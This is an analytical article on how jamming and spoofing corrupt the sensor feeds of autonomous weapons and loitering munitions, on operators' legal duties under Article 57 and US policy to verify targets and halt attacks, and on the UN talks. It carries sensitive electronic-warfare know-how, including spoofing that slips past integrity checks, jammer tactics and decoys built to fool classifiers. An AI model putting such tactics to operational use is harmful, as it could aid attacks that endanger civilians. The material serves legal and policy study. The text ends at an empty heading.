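# Recognising Jammed or Spoofed Sensor Data in Autonomous Weapons, and the Operator's Duty to Stop an Attack

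## What the operator supervises and how electronic warfare interferes

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. It acts on data such as satellite positions, radar tracks, camera images and radio messages, and an enemy can block or falsify nearly all of them. Doing so is part of electronic warfare, the use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to block, deceive or exploit an enemy's systems. Armed forces commonly put an operator in charge of each attack. The operator launches the weapon or supervises it in flight, while a commander authorises its use. Armed forces often expect the operator to notice when the data are wrong and suspend the attack. Whether the operator can do so depends on what the operator's screen shows and whether a command can still reach the weapon.

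### An attack from launch to impact

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In a hypothetical case, a commander has authorised a loitering munition attack on a mobile air-defence radar, which a reconnaissance aircraft detected an hour ago in a wood beside a village 40 kilometres away. The operator enters the search area, the type of vehicle to look for and a time limit for the search.

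A feed is a stream of data that the weapon or its operator relies on. The first feed in this attack is the reconnaissance report, which may already be out of date. The operator can still refuse to launch or ask for a newer picture. This is the only point at which the operator can intervene without a radio and without losing anything.

On the way to the wood, the munition finds its position using GPS or a similar satellite navigation system. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Accelerometers, gyroscopes, a compass and an altimeter provide a second, rougher estimate that needs no outside signal. The data link, a radio connection, sends the position and live video to the operator and the operator's commands to the munition. The operator can reroute the munition, tell it to wait, or recall it.

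Over the wood, the camera becomes the main feed. An image-recognition model compares the camera image with the vehicles in its training data and draws a labelled box around the best match. The operator looks at the box and label, and can reject the match if the vehicle looks more like a farm lorry. Other units may send the positions of friendly troops over the data link. A weapon that defends against aircraft would also use radar and IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves.

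Then the munition dives. The operator can still call off the attack for some seconds, until the munition is too low to turn away in time. After the impact the video stops, and the operator can only hold back the next munition.

The operator has never seen the wood directly. The dot on the map, the picture and the label all come from the same feeds that guide the weapon. For any intervention after launch, the operator also needs a working data link, first to see a reason to stop and then to send the order.

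### Lost feeds and false feeds

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", who compares a drone's radio link to a rap song from a loudspeaker. In his comparison, the simplest jammer is a much bigger loudspeaker, while a subtler one plays a second rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't pick out the first. When his unit spoofs a drone, it sends false commands "while pretending to be the original operator". For a time, one such command made drones disconnect from their controllers, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground.

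Data can also be wrong without enemy interference. A lens cracks, someone calibrates a compass badly, or a map file holds old coordinates. During an attack, the operator often cannot tell a fault from a deception, and may not need to. A contaminated feed is one that still delivers data, some or all of it false, whatever the cause. The term also covers a camera that delivers a sharp picture of a decoy.

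The more useful distinction for the operator is between a feed that has stopped and one that has become false. A satellite receiver without usable signals stops producing a position. Software can easily test for that, and the operator sees a warning, or a black window if the video has stopped. A well-made false signal passes the same test because it has the format and strength of a real one, and the receiver computes a position from it as usual.

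Suppose spoofing makes the munition's computed position drift slowly east. The autopilot corrects by steering west, so the dot on the operator's map stays on the planned line while the real munition moves further and further west of it. A person or a program can detect this only by comparing the computed position with independent evidence, such as the estimate from the accelerometers or a river that appears in the wrong place in the video.

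In practice the distinction is less clear. Weak jamming can make a receiver report positions that jump about. Video can freeze on its last good frame, and a report that arrives a minute late looks much like a current one. If the munition loses satellite navigation, its software can detect the loss at once, but the operator learns of it only over the data link. If an enemy jams both satellite navigation and the data link, the operator knows little more than that the link is lost.

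### Three arrangements for supervision

An operator's ability to respond to jamming or spoofing depends on the role that the weapon's designers and the military's procedures leave to a person. The US Department of Defense distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons. Academic writers more often speak of a person "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these two sets of terms roughly as in the first column below. The last column shows how jamming affects each arrangement.

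| Arrangement | Who selects the target | The operator's power during the attack | Effect of a broken data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack (semi-autonomous, "in the loop") | The operator | To approve or refuse | The weapon may pursue a target the operator has already approved; nobody can approve a new one |
| A person supervises and can stop the attack (operator-supervised, "on the loop") | The weapon | To override | The override disappears, while the weapon can still select targets |
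| Nobody can intervene after launch (autonomous) | The weapon, within limits from before launch | None | None, as far as supervision goes |

No one can control an ordinary cruise missile after launch if it lacks a data link either, but a person chose its coordinates. The autonomous weapons in the table choose their own targets.

One weapon can fit more than one row. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. A human piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, another American loitering munition, until the final dive, after which the munition could pursue the selected target even without a connection. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack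 radar transmitters without any supervision since the early 1990s. American policy does not forbid such weapons in principle. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no rule requiring a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite one.

The supervised weapon in the middle row is the one for which jamming matters most. Its operator is a safeguard only while the radio works, and the enemy has some say in that. Once the link fails, the weapon behaves like one that nobody can stop, unless its designers have made it break off by itself. The U.S. Department of Defense addressed a neighbouring problem in the 2012 edition of its directive on autonomous weapons, which it replaced in 2023. Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms had to be incapable of selecting new targets by themselves when communications failed. That rule stops a jammer from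 turning an approved attack into an unapproved one, at the price of making the jammer more effective. (The operator's own legal duty to suspend an attack is a separate matter.)

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

The threat of jamming explains much of the pressure towards autonomy. Atherton (2018), in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, called remotely piloted aircraft "an anomaly of open skies" because they work as long as no hostile aircraft or interference gets in their way. Atherton argued that the same machines would have to operate with minimal human control against an enemy who can jam.

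The designers of the munition over the wood had to decide in advance what it would do if its data link were jammed. It could turn back, circle until the link returned, or carry on. Turning back and circling are the cautious choices, but both give the enemy an easy defence. Secret's unit found that some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching the jammer off and on, his soldiers could keep such a drone in one place until it ran out of fuel. A military that loses drones this way has good reason to build the next model to carry on.

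To carry on when the enemy has jammed satellite navigation too, the munition must estimate its position from its own speed, heading and height, and errors build up. A crosswind of 5 metres per second that it cannot measure will push it 3 kilometres off course in ten minutes, which in this attack could mean searching the village instead of the wood. It can correct its position by matching the ground below against stored images, unless cloud, darkness or snow spoils the match. If it has no approved target yet, its recognition model must choose one without anybody looking at the box on the screen. The weapon therefore takes over decisions from the operator when its data are least reliable, and the operator, who has lost the video, cannot notice the problem.

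This argument is easy to overstate, because a drone can navigate without a link and still leave the choice of target to a person. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, while software on board let the drones continue after losing the signal. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report from June 2026, likewise found that jamming was driving the use of AI, but that people still flew the drones in Ukraine by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. On this evidence, jamming creates pressure to automate navigation and the final approach first, and the choice of target only later, if at all.

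A military can also respond to jamming with a better data link, and Russia spent much of 2026 doing so.

### Kyiv in late 2026

Russia attacks Kyiv mainly with the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design whose Russian versions are called Geran. Most public information about their guidance comes from Ukrainian officials, especially Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", who advises the Ukrainian president on defence technology.

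In a post that 24 Канал's *ВСУ делают все, что в их силах* (2026) summarised on 3 December, Beskrestnov described how Russia adapted its drones to Ukrainian jamming. Ukraine first built jamming defences that stopped the drones from finding targets by satellite navigation. Russia switched to steering them live by radio, and massed strikes on bridges, warehouses and businesses followed. Ukraine then hurriedly set up a second kind of jamming against the radio control.

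*'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) explains how the radio control reached so far. After SpaceX cut off the unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using in early February, Russia turned to mesh networks, in which each drone carries a radio that passes the signal on to others, starting from ground stations near the front or the border. On 29 September Russian forces released video of a strike on a Kyiv business centre. By Beskrestnov's account, a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second drone circled at nearly three kilometres, relaying the signal and filming. The operator could see the view from the drone and adjust its flight. In the terms used above, a person had full control of the attack and used it to hit an office building. A working data link therefore does not guarantee that anyone will use it to spare civilians.

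The second layer of jamming seems to have taken much of that control away. On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight. They damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy, and the mayor, Vitali Klitschko, reported nine dead and 47 injured. According to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Beskrestnov said that day that one electronic "dome" now blocks satellite navigation over the city and another blocks radio control, so the drones were striking practically anywhere, guided by their onboard systems. He added that jamming can neither bring a Shahed down nor direct it to a chosen area. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports the same statement and concludes that the domes don't affect a drone that uses neither signal.

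This is less certain evidence of drones *choosing* targets than the headlines suggest. Beskrestnov cited the day's events as evidence, but scattered hits across a city have several possible causes. A recognition system may have selected the buildings, or drones may have missed coordinates that a person chose. Beskrestnov's own post of 3 December at least partly supports the second explanation. In it, he describes "Susanin", a new Russian optical navigation system that is unaffected by jamming but still inaccurate, and says that a drone without any outside guidance uses internal sensors to continue towards a set point. He also attributes some of the hits on houses at the edge of the city to programmers who made the drones descend too low, and explicitly not to jamming.

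The reports also differ on what a jammed Shahed normally does. In NV's version of Beskrestnov's remarks, it searches for a target until its fuel runs out, though he said Russia used a different procedure on 2 December. In 24 Канал's version, it circles over the city in search of a signal. The difference matters because a drone that searches for a target is choosing what to attack itself instead of waiting for guidance.

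Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023 and that some of its designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts she cites suspect that the daylight raids serve to train and calibrate such systems. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said something similar about the V2U, a smaller Russian munition. It seems safe to conclude only that many of the drones over Kyiv on 2 December flew without any link to an operator, and that some of them may have selected what they hit. Whether or not a drone selected its own target, nobody on the Russian side could have called it off once it had lost its link.

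Ukraine still has strong reasons to keep jamming. A drone that circles is easier to shoot down, and Ukraine makes its own jammers but depends on other countries for effective missiles. "Any advantage you get is temporary," Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Laichter and Moroziuk. If Russia makes Susanin accurate, jamming satellite signals will be much less effective at diverting Russian drones, and Russian commanders will have less need for an operator who can see the target.

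## What the law and military rules require of the operator

The main legal rules on stopping an attack are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but most governments and lawyers accept the main duties in Article 57 as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. The article has no provision on jamming or spoofing, so an operator who suspects either has to rely on the general duties to verify the target and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

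### Two duties with different wording

Article 57(2)(a)(i) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Before attacking, they must take every feasible step to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The mobile radar beside the village qualifies by its nature. A farm lorry may qualify while enemy soldiers are using it to reach the front, and stop qualifying when they hand it back.

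Article 57(2)(b) applies when the verification was wrong or is out of date. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Unlike the verification duty, which requires effort from specified people, the duty to stop an attack does not specify whom it binds. It begins when an error becomes apparent.

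At the conference that drafted the treaty, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out the verification duty and the other precautions. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) shows that most states now take a wider view. The test in the British military manual is whether a person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack, which can include a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. By that test, the verification duty binds both the commander who authorised the attack on the radar and the operator, who can reroute the munition, make it wait or reject the match. An operator who can only press a button on command would be harder to include.

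The duty to stop an attack applies more clearly to the operator. According to a 1973 commentary on the draft treaty, which Sari cites, the drafters treated the people who launch an attack separately from those who plan it because earlier observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly since. An operator watching a live feed an hour after the reconnaissance report is in the same position.

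"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker may take into account the danger to friendly troops of getting a closer look, or the other demands on a scarce reconnaissance aircraft. The rule requires effort, not a correct result, and the drafting conference rejected a version that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified the target correctly. An operator whose munition hits a house because of excellent spoofing has not broken the rule merely by hitting it, but may well have broken it if ten seconds spent comparing the video with a map would have exposed the spoofing.

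The treaty text of the stop duty does not contain the word "feasible". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a March 2026 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, restates the duty as one to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable, because nobody can recall an artillery shell. But it could also mean that the duty never applies to an attacker who chooses a weapon nobody can stop, because stopping it would never be feasible.

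### Is there a duty to keep watch?

Article 57 does not expressly require the operator to look for errors during an attack, or the commander to choose a weapon that someone can still stop. The main legal dispute about the operator's role is whether the duty to stop an attack implies these requirements.

One argument against the implication rests on the wording. The drafters wrote "do everything feasible to verify" in one provision and "if it becomes apparent" in the next. Had they wanted a search for errors after launch, they could have repeated the first phrase. Military practice also supports this reading. Armies fire shells, rockets and missiles without a data link, and few lawyers think the crew's inability to see the target or recall the shot makes these weapons unlawful. According to Sari, some delegations at the UN talks on autonomous weapons resisted a broad definition because it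 might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces can use lawfully. A general duty to retain the means to stop an attack would also cover these missiles.

Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, argues instead that the Pentagon should stop focusing on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. In Deveraux's view, people always control such weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. People should therefore exercise their judgment before launch. Deveraux would train and certify the people who plan these attacks, and let a commander with a certified staff authorise them. A checklist would require the staff to set restrictions to suit each mission, and a formal investigation would follow any unintended attack. Deveraux cites mines and rapid missile defences as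 precedents, since armed forces have long used both without a person directly supervising each use of force.

This argument concerns American policy more than the meaning of Article 57, but it matters in practice because a safeguard that still works after jamming has cut the data link is very useful. However, restrictions set before launch depend on the same data as everything else the munition does. If the commander confines the munition to a two-kilometre square around the wood, it can stay inside the square only if its computed position is correct. Spoofing that shifts the computed position by a kilometre also shifts the square by a kilometre, and the new square may contain the village.

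The ICRC makes the fullest case for a duty to monitor an attack. It argues that an attacker must base decisions on current information, collected up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues afterwards. The ICRC concludes that designers must let the user monitor the circumstances of an attack and deactivate the weapon in time. If another available weapon would have let a person intervene and spare civilians, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use it instead of one that cannot be stopped. The attacker also cannot use a weapon's speed to excuse a failure to intervene if a slower option would have avoided the problem.

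On the narrow reading, the duty to stop an attack begins only when the operator happens to notice an error, so an operator could avoid the duty by switching off the screen. A defender of this reading would reply that the law can forbid operators from deliberately avoiding information without requiring them to pay constant attention. That reply is sound for a gunner with other work to do, but much less convincing for someone whose only task is to supervise one munition.

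Existing practice partly supports the ICRC's position. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, and most operate where there are no civilians. But armed forces may supervise their weapons out of prudence, not because they believe the law requires it. A 1907 treaty on sea mines is similarly ambiguous. It required certain mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them, which is an early rule for weapons outside their user's control, but it also suggests that states thought such a rule needed a special treaty.

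The ICRC accepts weapons that the user cannot monitor or deactivate, provided that they can destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that switches them off. It therefore does not call for a universal duty to keep a link open. It also asks states to write supervision and timely intervention into a new treaty, partly because governments disagree about what the existing rules require.

The ICRC argues that only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful and that, since the weapon selects its own target, the user must judge every possible strike in advance, at activation. Sari replies that this is impossible because the verification duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit, which has not yet been detected at activation. Knowing that air-defence radars are lawful targets doesn't establish that a shape under the trees is a radar and not a lorry. The duty therefore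 continues until the weapon or a person has identified the actual object.

Sari divides verification into four elements. Someone or something must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether such an object is a lawful target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one in question. Reliability matters most for contaminated feeds, because verifying a claim means testing whether it is accurate, not just collecting data that support it. Sari also cites the leading expert manual on air and missile warfare, under which sources must be reliable and sufficiently up to date, and attackers should consider possible enemy disinformation. A spoofed satellite signal is a form of disinformation.

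This gives the duty to keep watch a firmer basis than the words "becomes apparent". If verification continues until the strike and includes an assessment of reliability, someone or something must keep checking that the feeds are sound. Sari accepts that this could be a machine. The law requires human involvement, other things being equal, if a human can feasibly check the target with more confidence than the machine. But if human checking would be so slow that the military advantage would be lost, the machine may perform all four elements, provided it meets the required standard.

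Sari's account of machine verification is weakest on deception. His example is the Harpy, a munition that compares each radar signal it finds with a library of hostile radars and attacks a match. In his analysis, the Harpy assesses reliability by requiring the match to reach a set level of confidence. That test measures only how closely a signal resembles one in the library, so a decoy transmitter that copies the right signal will produce a high-confidence match and the Harpy will attack it. A machine can take over the assessment of reliability only if it also has integrity checks, which automatically test whether a feed is consistent with physics, its own past data or other feeds.

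The law seems to require the operator to keep watch as far as is feasible, as part of the duty to verify targets. An operator who has live video and two estimates of the munition's position must use them. A commander has no absolute duty to keep the means to stop an attack, but needs a good reason before launch to give them up. That decision should account for expected jamming and spoofing. The ICRC compares this to using a GPS-guided bomb, where the user has to understand how the bomb will behave if the enemy spoofs GPS.

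### A suspect position over the wood

Suppose the munition is close to the wood when its satellite receiver and onboard sensors begin to give different positions. The difference is now 600 metres and growing. Either spoofing or ordinary sensor drift would explain this, and cloud hides the river that would show which it is. Through a gap in the cloud, the recognition model finds a vehicle at the edge of some trees and labels it an air-defence radar. The nearest houses should be 400 metres from the wood. The data link is working.

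On the narrow reading, the operator may continue, because all that has become apparent is that two numbers differ, which is not evidence that the vehicle is civilian. The operator would have to stop if the video showed a farm lorry or a village street. The commander was responsible for considering, before launch, whether the weapon was suitable for a place where the enemy might spoof its position.

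On the broad reading, the operator has to try to resolve the doubt first. The munition can circle in the meantime, though this uses fuel and gives the radar a chance to drive away and air defences a chance to shoot the munition down. While it circles, the operator can wait for the river to appear, compare the trees with the reconnaissance picture, or ask a neighbouring unit whether its satellite receivers are also giving odd readings. Such modest steps would be hard to call infeasible while the munition still has fuel for the search.

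If the doubt remains, whether the operator may attack depends on how much doubt the law allows, and states disagree on this. Sari collects the competing standards. The ICRC, in its commentary on the treaty, calls for more information even if the doubt is slight, which many lawyers reject as unrealistic in war. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom treats the target as protected only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest belief, held in good faith, which excludes mere speculation. Sari favours a sliding standard that depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake, and it would be strict here because the houses are so close to the wood.

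How the munition uses the position data also matters, perhaps more than the choice of reading. If the munition flies to a set of coordinates and hits what is there, the position is the only evidence of what it will hit, and an error of 600 metres could put it among the houses. That target would not be verified under the French or Spanish standard. If the munition recognises the radar by camera, a wrong position does not change what the target is. But the commander approved an attack in a particular place, with an estimate of how many civilians were nearby. An uncertain position makes that estimate uncertain too, so the operator would need the video to show the surroundings as well as the vehicle.

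If the enemy jams the data link during the pause, the operator can do nothing more under either reading. Attention then turns to the commander and the designers, who could have foreseen the jamming and set a stop condition that would make the munition break off the attack by itself. The two readings differ most when the operator still has a link and a few minutes to act.

### The American rules

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (current edition January 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or when a person must exercise it. The wording is compatible with both Deveraux's view that the judgment belongs before launch and a requirement to watch the whole flight.

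The directive is more specific about tests. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" (quoted in Deveraux). Jamming and spoofing are obvious examples, so a test on a range with no interference and perfect satellite reception would not satisfy this requirement.

Another clause comes closest to an American duty to stop. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. If it can't, it must terminate the attack or obtain further input from the operator before it continues. This rule governs the weapon's design. A munition that has lost its position can no longer establish that it is inside the permitted area, so its software should end the attack or request input. If the enemy has also jammed the data link, the software can only end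 the attack. But if the munition has accepted a false position, as in the case of the shifted square, its software will detect no reason to do either. The clause therefore protects well against lost feeds, but it gives little protection against false ones unless the designers add integrity checks that expose the false position.

The directive provides for displays that trained people can readily understand, feedback on the state of the weapon, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. It also requires operators to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual partly explains what that means. Sari points out that the first feasible precaution it lists is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind the choice of target. An American operator with a suspect feed is therefore not much freer than a British one, although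 the United States never ratified Additional Protocol I.

Deveraux finds that the directive describes at length how new weapons are approved, a process involving several under-secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but gives commanders little guidance on when and how to use the weapons. In particular, the clauses above do not specify how far two position estimates must disagree to justify a pause by the operator.

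The Pentagon issued Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 in December 2024 to cover operational and live-fire testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. The manual sets duties for the people who organise the tests and contains no instruction for the operator to stop an attack. Good testing still matters to the operator, because a strange position on the screen can only be interpreted if somebody has already found out what the weapon does when its receiver accepts a false signal. The 2023 edition of the directive that defines autonomous weapons was still current American policy in August 2026, when Sari relied on it for that definition. The manual's status in late 2026 is less certain.

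### The UN negotiations

Governments have spent years discussing whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts worked on a draft, the "rolling text". The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyses, would require every use of an autonomous weapon to comply with the existing law on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also calls for an appropriate level of human judgment and control, which depends on the context and does not imply constant direct control.

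The June text does not settle the dispute over the operator's role. One paragraph requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must make the assessment, or that a person must answer for it while a machine does much of the assessing. Several delegations objected that the concept of context-dependent control was too vague, or that it did not reflect an existing legal rule.

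A later draft came closer to a duty to keep the means of stopping an attack. It listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and assurances that only a human could change its target or mission. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep both points, but the final report may not contain them both. The experts adopted that report by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Turkey's delegate, by contrast, stated in another UN transcript that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's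 use.

The review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide the next step. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a supporter of new rules, describes how the proposal was weakened over the last days. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

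The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its legal status. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The decision gives the operator no new duty or power to stop an attack. Because the process runs by consensus, either country can block a binding rule in 2028.

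## How each feed goes wrong and what the operator can see

An operator needs to know what a feed looks like when it fails to judge whether it is reliable. The signs of false data differ from feed to feed, and are often only one or two odd details on a display that otherwise looks normal.

### Satellite navigation

The best evidence on false satellite navigation comes from airliners, which pick up the same false signals that armed forces broadcast against drones and missiles. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and officials, found that spoofing affected about 41,000 flights in one month of summer 2024. A receiver normally supplies position, height, speed and the exact time. The workgroup distinguishes an unavailable receiver, which supplies nothing, from a contaminated one, which supplies false data that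 other systems keep using.

When the satellite-navigation receiver is unavailable, the crew loses fairly few functions. They cannot fly satellite-guided approaches, part of the ground-proximity warning system stops working, and the aircraft no longer broadcasts its position. They can still navigate by inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) or ground radio beacons.

A contaminated receiver causes many more failures, because it passes false data to other systems and the crew often cannot isolate it. The navigation computer can check the aircraft's position against radio beacons at stored locations, but if it has already accepted a false position far away, it rejects the real beacons as too distant. Some newer computers select whichever source reports the highest accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report a very high one. Many inertial systems built since about 2010 use satellite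 data to correct drift, so spoofing can corrupt their position too, although they also calculate a separate position from the inertial sensors alone.

False time and height spread in the same way. The satellite receiver sets the aircraft's clock, which timestamps messages on the data link. The ground-proximity warning system compares position and height with a terrain map, so false values can set off a warning when there is no high ground nearby, sometimes long after the aircraft has left the area where it was spoofed. Some weather radars take their position from that warning system. Crews have reported thunderstorms missing from the display after spoofing, though radio interference could also explain this. A pilot puzzled by the display would have to trace the error back through the warning system to the satellite receiver.

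The signs can be obvious. A photograph in the workgroup's report shows the cockpit display of an Airbus A320 cruising over Iraq, with a satellite ground speed of zero and a wrong height, while the navigation computer still has the right position. Other false positions stay fixed at a distant airport or move in circles, but some follow realistic paths. Controllers regularly saw aircraft leave Larnaca, Tel Aviv and Beirut on the wrong track, sometimes towards restricted areas, often without the crews knowing. The controllers could see the error because their radar measures an aircraft's position without using its satellite receiver.

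The airline figures are a poor guide to how often weapons fail like this, because a munition has fewer systems than an airliner and a military receiver may be harder to deceive. But errors can spread from one system to another in similar ways. Spoofing can steer a munition off course or give it a false height that makes it dive too early or too late. The operator might notice a speed of zero in flight, a clock that jumps, or a satellite height that differs from the altimeter's.

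Another sign is a sudden change in the wind, which software can calculate by comparing speed through the air with speed over the ground. A slow drift in the false position is hard to detect this way. If the false position moves 600 metres in ten minutes, the calculated wind changes by only one metre per second.

The camera, checked against a map, is often the most useful independent source. In April 2026 the director of Perun, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a camera-based system that recognises spoofing and takes over navigation, with an error of up to 5% (razomua.media, *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed*). If he meant 5% of the distance flown, the camera's estimate could be 2 kilometres out after the 40-kilometre flight to the wood. That is accurate enough to expose a jump to a distant airport, but not to settle a 600-metre discrepancy over the wood unless the camera also found a landmark,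 such as the river.

(A receiver can also stay corrupted after the interference ends, which matters for any decision to resume an attack.)

### The data link and the video

When jamming breaks the data link, the video freezes, breaks up or goes black. Pilots increasingly rely on software to finish the attack without the link, as TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) reported. With Ukrainian guidance kits, the operator flies the drone close to the target and draws a box around the target on the display, and the software steers the rest of the way (Wilson and Donnelly, *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, 2026).

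The last picture the operator receives may therefore show the right target in the box even if the drone then hits something else. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. If the link had broken after the lock-on, the operator would probably have counted a hit.

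Newer guidance software may work better under jamming. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, mentions the Bumblebee, a drone used by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade. Its software can pick out a particular target from a database and guide the drone to impact despite jamming, with or without a pilot. The pilot still needs a second drone, or somebody on the ground, to learn what happened after the picture went black.

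Late video is more deceptive than lost video. If the picture is three seconds old, a munition flying at 30 metres per second is 90 metres beyond the place shown, and somebody may have walked up to the target since. The operator can recognise a frozen picture if the height and speed readings beside it keep changing. Smooth video with a constant delay has no such sign, so the operator needs a time stamp on each image to compare with a clock independent of the munition.

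A spoofed clock can also affect the operator's commands. OPSGROUP describes how two aviation data-link systems respond. In one, the ground system can reject the aircraft's messages as too old or as coming from the future. Messages to the aircraft also become invalid, but the crew isn't told. The other system can mark a message as delayed but still lets the crew answer it.

Designers might sensibly make a weapon ignore commands with the wrong timestamp, so that it does not act on old ones. If spoofing changed the weapon's clock, it might also ignore a genuine order to stop. The operator would still have good video, but the stop button would do nothing. This risk is inferred from the spoofing of airliners, and there seems to be no public case of a weapon failing this way, but it is a good reason for the weapon to acknowledge every command. If no acknowledgement came, the operator would at least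 know that the order had not got through.

Messages from other units can be false even when the link works. Encryption can show that a message comes from a friendly patrol, but not that the position it reports is correct. If the patrol's satellite receiver gives a false position, the operator sees a friendly symbol in an empty field and no symbol where the soldiers are. A voice call in which they describe their surroundings could expose the error.

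### Radar tracks

A radar measures the distance and direction of objects that reflect its signal. Software joins successive detections into a track with a speed and a heading, which the operator sees as a symbol moving across a map, often with a label. Jamming can hide objects behind noise or leave the radar with a direction but no distance. Birds, weather and wind turbines can also produce tracks, even without enemy interference. The operator may see tracks that start and stop abruptly, or one that changes speed faster than any aircraft could.

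Decoy aircraft leave no such traces, because the radar has detected a real object and measured it correctly. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two Russian decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, which look enough like an armed Shahed on radar that defenders treat them as threats. He cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones launched at Ukraine. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. An automatic defence that fires at every decoy will use up its missiles.

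The operator can't ignore tracks that look like decoys. The Associated Press' *Operation False Target* (2024) found that the Russian factory building the decoys was also making drones with thermobaric warheads, which kill by blast and heat, and that Russia planned to mix the two. For both, a radar track gives the operator the same kinds of data: position, speed and heading. A camera pointed along the radar's line of sight could provide further evidence if the drone is close enough and the night is clear enough.

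Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys. He argues that armed forces should use deception against automated classifiers as well as commanders, but acknowledges that the effect on classifiers is a proposal he has not seen tested in practice. He also expects a classifier trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake. If he is right, a decoy is most effective when it first appears, before anyone has collected examples for training.

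### Identification friend or foe

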